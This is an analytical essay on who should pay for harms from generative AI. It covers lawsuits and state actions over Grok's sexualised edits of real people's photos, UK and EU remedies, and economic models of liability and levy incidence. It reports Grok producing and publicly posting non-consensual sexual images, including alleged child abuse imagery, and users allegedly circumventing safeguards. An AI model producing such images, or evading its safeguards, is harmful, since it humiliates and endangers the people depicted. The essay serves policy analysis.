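On 24 December 2025, X let all its users ask Grok to edit a photograph by tagging Grok in a post, and Grok posted the result publicly in reply. Users soon asked it to undress women, and the pictures became more explicit in the first week of January. On 8 January, xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers. According to Berger Montague, researchers estimated the next day that Grok was still producing 1,500 sexualised pictures an hour. About a week after adding the paywall, xAI said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people in this way, but only in some countries.

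The complaint cites two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted, though neither shows how many people could bring a claim. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result to just over 3 million, or 65%, over 11 days. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. The group did not examine users' requests, so its figure may include images of imaginary people and of people who had asked for pictures of themselves.

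### The private lawsuits

The law firm Berger Montague filed the South Carolina woman's case as a proposed class action in San José on 23 January. The claims against xAI include defective design, negligence, public nuisance and defamation. The suit also relies on a California law against using someone's likeness for advertising or sales without consent, which sets a minimum award of $750 per person. For 10,000 people, that would total $7.5 million, while the DEFIANCE Act's $150,000 per person would total $1.5 billion, a difference that matters a great deal when the defendant can pay.

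By July the case had four plaintiffs, all using pseudonyms, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A woman from Ohio said that Grok had posted at least six altered pictures of her. A man from New Jersey found two altered pictures of himself after posting a shirtless photograph. The fourth plaintiff says her father used Grok to make childhood pictures of her look sexual. Those pictures never appeared on X. The police had arrested her father on charges involving child abuse imagery, and she learned of it in February.

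Most of the court's rulings so far have been about procedure. xAI argued that the three X users had accepted terms requiring them to sue in northern Texas, because they had clicked "Got it" on a notice and kept using their accounts. The users' lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which notice each person saw. xAI's argument would be harder to make against the fourth plaintiff, since nobody claims that she used X. xAI also wanted the case paused because of related criminal proceedings.

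On 30 July the judge let the plaintiffs stay pseudonymous because he found their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September he declined to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Settling where the case would be heard took about eight months, and neither ruling decided whether xAI had done anything wrong.

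Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, had less success in keeping her case in the court she chose. She sued xAI in New York in January, saying that Grok had made sexual pictures of her, some based on photographs from her childhood. The judge denied her request for an immediate order against the company, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that he later decided to send the case to Texas and, in July, refused to delay the move.

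xAI has also sued St. Clair in Texas, claiming that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). In August the company asked the Texas court to keep that suit alive. A victim who expects a countersuit has to add the expense of defending it to *C*, and few people have St. Clair's public profile to help them raise the money.

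Other cases concern children. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child abuse imagery. Miller (2026) describes the case as a possible test of Section 230 in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. Huo (2026) reports in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* that by July a class action over such imagery also named Stability AI, which develops the Stable Diffusion image models. New plaintiffs say people used the two companies' tools to make explicit pictures of them as children.

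The claims against the two companies may depend on different evidence. xAI runs Grok on computers it controls, so it can check each request and each picture. Stability AI has released models that anyone can download, and it can't see or block what people do with them. A case over a downloaded model would have to focus on choices the company made before release, such as which pictures it used for training and whether it tested the model for abuse.

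### Whether to blame the user or the design

The company says the people who asked for the pictures are responsible. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes its statement that they deliberately broke its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards." The company also says it promptly tightened its protections and keeps testing them. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI Sues Grok User For Generating Nonconsensual Sexualized Deepfakes*.

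That lawsuit may deter other users, and it fits the view that a wrongdoer should answer for what he did, but it does not compensate the people in the pictures. If xAI wins damages and the man has little money, the company could compete with his victims for it.

The claimants answer that xAI could have prevented the pictures however badly its users behaved. Berger Montague says rival companies removed sexual material from training data, hired outsiders to look for weaknesses, blocked suspicious requests and checked each picture before anyone saw it. It also cites Grok's published instructions, under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless told otherwise. It notes that xAI advertised a "spicy" mode and that Grok itself posted the pictures on X.

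xAI's case for blaming users will depend on what they had to do to get the pictures. If someone spent hours defeating a filter, the filter may still have been reasonable. The case is much weaker if a plain request to remove a woman's clothes was enough, as the plaintiffs allege. The later restrictions suggest that xAI could have prevented many of the pictures. The plaintiffs can't use those restrictions in federal court to prove an earlier defect, but they may use them if xAI denies that better safeguards were possible.

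xAI may also invoke Section 230. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, a case in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools could make it a creator of unlawful content, though the decision doesn't bind other courts.

### Virginia, Oregon and Minnesota

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against the company. Both states accuse the companies behind X and Grok of misleading consumers about safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was unlawful. Virginia says its investigators were still getting inconsistent results shortly before it filed. No court has ruled on these allegations.

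Popular AI (2026) reports in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* that Virginia and Oregon both want court orders to stop the alleged violations and make the companies give up related profits. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each deliberate violation and Oregon up to $25,000. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. If a court found 100 of them, the maximum would be $2.5 million, regardless of how many Oregonians Grok had depicted.

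Virginia also wants restitution for consumers. In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Virginia's attorney general says the case seeks justice for the millions of Virginians with X accounts who were misled about their safety. A woman who never used X, but whose colleague gave her photograph to Grok, would have trouble claiming that the company misled her as a customer.

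Since 1 August 2026, a Minnesota law has barred companies from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photograph did not. According to BillTrack50, people in the pictures can sue for mental anguish, punitive damages and legal fees, and the state can seek up to $500,000 per violation. Under a law like this, Anna would not have to prove a design defect or a physical injury.

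xAI sued to block it on free-speech grounds. The company objects that the law has no exemption for companies that make good-faith efforts to prevent abuse, and that it covers pictures whose subjects had agreed to them, Fortune (2026) reported. The second objection has some force, since an adult who alters a picture of herself harms nobody. The first raises the choice between negligence and strict liability again. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, writes that the case may settle what an AI company must have known before a state can hold it liable.

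Judge Donovan Frank refused in September to suspend the law while the case continued. He wrote that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" but left the free-speech question for later (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). On 2 October a federal appeals court paused enforcement in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*).

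### Britain and the European Union

In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent has been a crime since January 2024, and making one has been a crime since February 2026. A criminal court can order the offender to pay compensation. The person depicted can also sue for harassment, misuse of private information or breach of data protection law, but the law sets no fixed sum for damages. In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), the High Court awarded about £97,000 to a woman whose partner had secretly filmed her and put the pictures online. Those pictures were real and she had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, so someone who is depicted in a fake picture and has no diagnosis is likely to receive less.

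EU data protection law lets people claim for distress as well as financial loss, which makes it more useful here than the new product liability rules. People may also be able to claim against the website that hosted the material. In *Russmedia* (2025), somebody had used a woman's photographs in an advertisement on a Romanian website that falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The website removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the website shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement and could not rely on the usual protection for hosts. A Romanian court had originally awarded her €7,000, and legal fees could easily use up an award of that size.

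Platforms in the EU must also act promptly on reports of illegal pictures, and large ones risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Under the 2024 directive on support for victims of online violence, member states have until June 2027 to criminalise making and publishing fake sexual pictures without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. They must also let victims claim full compensation from the offender, though he may have little money, like the man who made Anna's picture.

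### Who receives the fines

Regulators can afford to bring cases that victims can't, but the penalties seldom go to the people depicted. In November 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, imposed a £50,000 fine on the operator of a site that undresses people in photographs, for failing to check visitors' ages. The fine went to the Treasury. In September 2025, in a case brought by the eSafety Commissioner, an Australian court ordered a man who had posted fake sexual pictures of well-known women to pay A$343,500, which also went to the government.

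Ofcom and the European Commission also opened investigations into Grok in January 2026. The Commission had fined X €120 million the month before, for misleading verification badges and other matters unrelated to sexual images. If either body fines X over Grok, the women depicted will not automatically get a share, but a finding that X broke the law could help them in their own lawsuits.

Minnesota's law comes closer to returning the money to victims, because it sends the penalties through the state budget to grants for victim services. A woman might get counselling paid for by the company whose tool made the image of her. But the state can't collect penalties while the appeals court's order remains in force.

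## Who should be charged, and who would end up paying

Minnesota's law charges the company that offers an image tool, regardless of who typed the request. This makes sense if the company could have prevented the image at lower cost than anyone else the law can reach. But the company's owners may pass most of the charge on to customers who have never made a harmful image.

### Care and activity

A company can reduce the harm its product does by taking more care over each use or by selling fewer uses. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates both with the example of drivers. Even a careful driver occasionally hits a pedestrian, and the risk grows with every mile. Under a negligence rule, he owes nothing if he was careful, so he has no reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to drive. If he drives a taxi, his fares won't cover the accidents that happen despite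 his care, and passengers will take too many rides. Strict liability would raise his fares by the expected cost of those accidents.

The image tool from earlier works the same way. Its safeguard costs 4 cents a use and leaves 3 cents of expected harm. Suppose people would like to make 100 million pictures a year, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10 cents. If the price covers only the safeguard, as it would under negligence, they make the 60 million pictures worth more than 4 cents. If it also covers the remaining harm, they make only the 30 million worth more than 7 cents. The 30 million pictures made only at the lower price are worth 5.5 cents each on average but cost society 7 cents each, a total loss of $450,000 a year.

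In Shavell's notation, *z* is the number of uses and *b*(*z*) is their total benefit. Society gains from more uses until the benefit of one more, *b*′(*z*), falls to *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the harm that care does not prevent. Under negligence, a careful firm is not liable for that remaining harm, so it keeps adding uses until *b*′(*z*) falls to *x*. The excess use is therefore small when care prevents nearly all the harm and large when it prevents little.

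A court could in principle limit the number of uses as well, but it would have to know how many were worth having. Courts also struggle with precautions they can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks his mirror, and an equivalent for AI might be how thoroughly a company tests a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Strict liability encourages hidden precautions too, because a company pays less when it causes less harm.

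If strict liability is reserved for uncommon activities, it would not cover a tool with millions of users. Shavell (2018) argues against that limit in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Popularity seems a poor reason for leniency, since every use adds to the harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent.

### Who can prevent each cost

The table applies Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider to three costs.

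| Party | Essays written by AI | Junk submissions | Synthetic sexual imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can mark its text, but can't tell coursework from other writing | Can make models more accurate | Can filter training data and test before release |
| Deployer | Can stop advertising undetectable essays | Can make a tool test its findings before sending them | Can refuse requests and check every picture |
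| User | Can do the work, but gains by not doing it | Can check before sending, if competent | Can simply not make the picture, but is hard to identify |
| Host | Has little influence | Can limit submissions or require a deposit | Can remove copies once somebody has posted them |
| Party harmed | Can supervise exams | Can screen some submissions automatically | Can do almost nothing |
| Best placed | The university, helped by developers' marks | The sender, under limits the host sets | The deployer, then the host |

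On the earlier figures, supervising an exam costs a university about £1 a student, excluding the room. A developer can't prevent cheating as cheaply by refusing to write coursework, because a request for 1,500 words on the causes of the First World War looks the same whether it comes from a student or from a teacher who wants a model answer.

A watermark would let honest customers carry on as before. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in a test of nearly 20 million answers from its chatbot Gemini. But OpenAI has said that its own text watermark is much less reliable after someone translates the text or has another model reword it, which a student can do for free. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users in an OpenAI survey said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Requiring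 only one company to watermark its text would therefore move some of the cheating to its rivals, while requiring all the large developers to do so would catch at least the students who don't bother to translate or reword the text.

The sender of a bug report knows whether anyone has tested it, so checking it before sending usually takes less work than checking it on arrival. A host can push senders to check, for instance by refusing a fourth report from an account whose first three were false. At curl, though, better models probably did more than any rule to stop false reports. The accurate reports that replaced them are a problem because there are so many, not because senders are careless, so a negligence rule would do nothing about them.

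For sexual imagery, the person who makes the picture is the cheapest cost avoider if the test counts only the cost of stopping, which is nothing. But the threat of damages means little to someone who is anonymous or has no money. The test also has to include the cost of getting a party to act, and that favours charging the deployer, which can check every request and every picture with the same software.

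Limiting access is a weak substitute for such checks, as Grok's paywall on X showed. Provenance marks, which record where a picture came from, don't prevent humiliation either, but they could help a victim or a compensation fund trace the tool that made the picture.

### When both sides have to act

For coursework, the best result probably requires action by both universities and developers. Suppose cheating does $100 of damage per student each year, a university can spend $20 on better exams, and developers can spend $10 on watermarking AI-generated text (these figures are invented).

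| Who acts | Spending | Remaining damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Developers only | $10 | $80 | $90 |
| University only | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| Both | $30 | $25 | $55 |

If developers had to compensate the university in full, the university would have no reason to improve its exams, and the total cost would be $90. If the university bore the whole loss, developers would do nothing, and the total would be $60. Under a negligence rule, the total would be $55, because developers would mark their text to avoid liability and the university would improve its exams to reduce the damage it still had to bear.

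Strict liability can also reach $55 if the university can claim only if it took reasonable care itself (a defence of contributory negligence). The developers would then pay the remaining $25. Under either rule, a court must decide what reasonable care means for at least one side, which is hard when the answer changes with each new model.

Even then, one side will do too much. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based only on each side's care and the harm done can get both sides' activity right, because each side would have to bear the full loss to choose the right amount. Developers sell too much essay writing under negligence, and universities set too many take-home essays under strict liability with the defence. It seems better to leave the remaining loss with the university, because it can change its assessments more easily than a developer can sell fewer essays without also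 selling fewer business letters.

Sarel found in *Restraining ChatGPT* that the European Union's proposals of 2021 and 2022 did not follow the distinction between harms that only one side can prevent and harms that both can. Both sides can help prevent the harm from invented references, for example. A researcher can look up the sources a chatbot cites, though this takes effort and sometimes expertise, and the developer can make the chatbot invent fewer references.

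### Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

A developer may train a model, a second company may build an app on it, and a third party may misuse the app. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to such chains and warns that any party that could reduce a loss but isn't exposed to it will invest too little in preventing it. For example, the human who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the faulty component is not.

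A rule aimed only at app companies can even reduce safety, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). A simple version of the paper's model, with invented figures, illustrates how. Each unit of safety in the finished app earns $4, which the developer and the app company split equally. Adding *s* units costs either of them *s*² dollars. Without regulation, each adds one unit, so the app has two units and the developer makes a profit of $3.

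Now suppose the law requires the finished app to have at least 1.6 units of safety. If the developer adds none, the app company will supply all 1.6 itself, because it still makes 64 cents. The developer then makes $3.20, so it prefers to add nothing, and safety falls from 2 units to 1.6. Requiring one unit from the developer as well would restore the total to 2.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, did not find this effect in a model with several competing app companies and different assumptions about the cost of safety. In that model, minimum standards for either the developer or the app companies raise investment in safety, though strict standards cut profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Without regulation, the developer may still invest too little because it receives only part of the value its safety work creates for the app companies.

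Both models leave out much of a bystander's loss, because the companies in them invest in safety only when it earns them revenue or avoids a cost to themselves. The models support putting some duty on the developer, but not any particular kind of duty. Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that his model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) compare liability rules in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. In their model, an expert, such as a doctor, uses advice from an AI system to choose between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a third party. The advice is sound with probability *ρ* and otherwise no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check it, but a check catches only some errors. The developer can spend money to raise *ρ*, but the expert can't see whether it has done so.

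If the expert is liable, she checks the system's advice whenever checking is worthwhile, but the developer does not invest in accuracy because the expert can't see an improvement and won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the expert may follow the advice without checking. In one numerical illustration by De Chiara and colleagues, a liable expert ignores the system when *ρ* is below about 14%, checks its advice when *ρ* is between about 14% and 89%, and trusts it above that. An expert who is not liable acts on every favourable answer without checking, because her reputation alone gives her too little reason to be careful.

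They conclude that making the expert liable can be better only when it leads her to check. Once the technology is accurate enough, the developer should be liable. But if experts could observe accuracy, making them liable would be enough, because they would pay more for a better system. That is a good argument for independent testing. The model assumes that everyone can pay for the harm they do.

This analysis fits invented citations and false bug reports, because the people who send them mostly want to be right, but not cheating or fake nudes, where the software does what the user wants. Even for honest mistakes, the answer depends on the circumstances. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) also reaches conditional conclusions, and adds that developers can design the records their later liability depends on.

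How courts divide an award matters as much to the victim as who is liable. Suppose a jury awards a woman $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to a penniless user and 30% to the app company. If each defendant pays only its own share, she collects $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from the company, which may then try to recover $70,000 from the user.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, recommends joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users of generative AI, because jurors may shift blame towards the user, who usually has less money. The results suggest jurors would be unlikely to find a careful company negligent just to get the victim paid. The study acknowledges that the rule could slow innovation at smaller firms.

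### Models that nobody can withdraw

A company that runs its own model can add a filter at any time, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change copies people have already downloaded or limit how often they use them. A charge for later harm can influence what the developer releases next, but the developer could take precautions with this model only before releasing it.

In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular people, 96% of them women. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer. The developer of the original model can't stop people from making variants once it is released, but the sites that distribute them can make them harder to find. In May 2025, Civitai, a large host of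 such models, banned those that depict real people, partly under pressure from payment companies.

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that developers who give models away should still owe ordinary care. Exempting them would repeat the discredited doctrine that charities need not pay for the harm they do. This seems right, as long as courts judge only what the developer did before release. Strict liability for everything people later did with the model would be harder to defend, because it might end the free release of models that hospitals and universities also use and would do little about existing copies.

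The case for corrective charges is also weaker when a release cannot be reversed. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that such charges can fail when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and keep their beliefs private. Suppose a tool earns its developer 10 cents per use. The developer expects each use to cause 3 cents of harm, and the regulator expects 15. If the developer will be charged for the actual harm, it expects to make 7 cents per use and releases the tool, while the regulator expects society to lose 5. If the regulator is right, the charge will show the developer that its estimate was too low, but by then the release cannot be undone.

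Guerreiro and colleagues propose letting a regulator require a trial with a limited number of users and then decide whether to allow a wider release. A trial is valuable when the release can still be stopped afterwards, so the developer of an open-weight model would need to run the trial on its own computers before anyone could download the model.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a related policy in which a bank gets early access to an AI that finds software flaws. Greater liability makes the bank repair more, but it can also make attackers hurry, so partial liability is sometimes best. A longer head start favours greater liability. Publishing the AI's weights immediately gives the bank no head start.

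### How a charge moves through prices

Suppose a legislature has chosen whom to charge. Incidence, meaning who is left poorer after prices adjust, depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Economists measure that response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small charge on each unit is

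supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

with both elasticities taken as positive. If supply has an elasticity of 3 and demand an elasticity of 1, buyers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%.

The side of a market that responds more to a price change bears less of a charge, whether the law collects it from buyers or sellers. For example, suppliers of a $20 subscription might be charged 40 cents for each one sold, with an elasticity of 1 for demand and 3 for supply. If the price rises to $20.30, buyers pay 1.5% more and buy 1.5% fewer subscriptions. Sellers keep $19.90 after the charge, which is 0.5% less, so they also offer 1.5% fewer. Supply therefore still equals demand, with buyers bearing 30 cents of the charge and sellers 10 cents.

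Schools are among the buyers. California State University's contract for ChatGPT costs about $11.3 million a year. If a 3% levy applied when the contract was renewed and buyers bore 75% of it, the university would pay roughly $250,000 a year more. It would be worse off unless it received at least that much from the levy's proceeds. The legislature could exempt schools' purchases, but students who buy their own subscriptions would still pay the higher price.

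Higher prices can be useful. Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective tax often works by raising prices, because people then buy less of the harmful product. Shavell's taxi fares work the same way. But this works poorly with flat subscriptions, because a student who has already paid for the month pays nothing extra for another essay. In Tsoy's model, similarly, per-token fees discourage use but fixed fees do not.

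Buyers also pay less when the charge depends on a company's conduct. Under the two-rate charge described earlier, a careful image company pays 4 cents for its safeguard and 3 cents in levy, while a careless one pays 8 cents. If careful companies serve most of the market, competition will keep the price increase to about 7 cents, and the careless company must absorb the remaining cent or install the safeguard.

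### Market power, free accounts and investors' money

The formula does not hold when sellers have market power, meaning that they can raise prices without losing most of their customers. A single seller with constant costs and a straight-line demand curve passes on half of a charge. But if demand has a constant elasticity of 2, the most profitable price is twice the seller's cost, so a 1-cent charge raises the price by 2 cents. Taxing a company with market power therefore does not guarantee that its shareholders will pay.

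The evidence on market power is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. However, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, handled about 80% of tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter despite costing about six times as much as open ones. Customers who pay that much more would probably not leave over a 2% levy, even if open models were exempt.

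Because free accounts have no price to raise, a company could respond to a charge on each use by lowering the daily limit, showing more advertisements or switching free users to a weaker model. Users would then bear part of the charge as worse service, which wouldn't show up in a study of prices. Lower limits might reduce the use of chatbots to write essays more than a slightly more expensive subscription would, but they would also affect pupils who can't afford a tutor or a better chatbot.

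Investors may bear much of a levy at first. Several leading developers still lose money, and Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets the simple per-token prices they charge software companies as a sign that they value growth over short-term profit. A company that already sells cheaply to win customers might absorb the levy too. But if the levy reduces investors' expected return, they will invest less in new capacity, and prices will later be higher than without the levy. Supply usually responds more over years than over months, so the buyers' share should grow.

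The best available estimates of how buyers respond to price come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which covers business use through OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. It puts the short-run demand elasticity just above 1 for one provider's version of one model. If that provider raises its price, customers can get the same model elsewhere, but switching would not avoid a levy on the whole industry. Demand in the whole market is therefore probably less elastic. With a supply elasticity of 3, lowering the demand elasticity from 1.1 to 0.5 raises the buyers' share of the levy from 73% to 86%. The study has no matching estimate for supply and does not cover students' chatbot subscriptions, so the 75% in the example is only an illustration.

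### What to measure

Regulators could test safeguards to find out who can prevent each harm at the lowest cost. They could send every image tool the same requests before and after it adds a filter, then count the sexual pictures of real people that get through and the innocent requests it refuses. Combined with what the company spends on each check, these counts would give the cost of preventing each picture. For coursework, researchers could ask students to disguise watermarked essays, see how many succeed within an hour, and compare the cost of catching each case with the cost of supervising an exam. A platform that hosts many software projects could introduce submission limits at a random half of them, then count the useful reports lost and the junk avoided.

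To measure who ends up paying a levy, economists would need one that starts in one place before others. They could then compare places with and without the levy, looking at the price of the same plan, the limits on free accounts and the terms schools get when they renew. Comparing only prices before and after the levy would mislead them. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, the cost of using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by about 90% in its first 16 months on the market. At that rate, prices fall by 2% about every four days, which would hide a 2% levy even if customers paid all of it.
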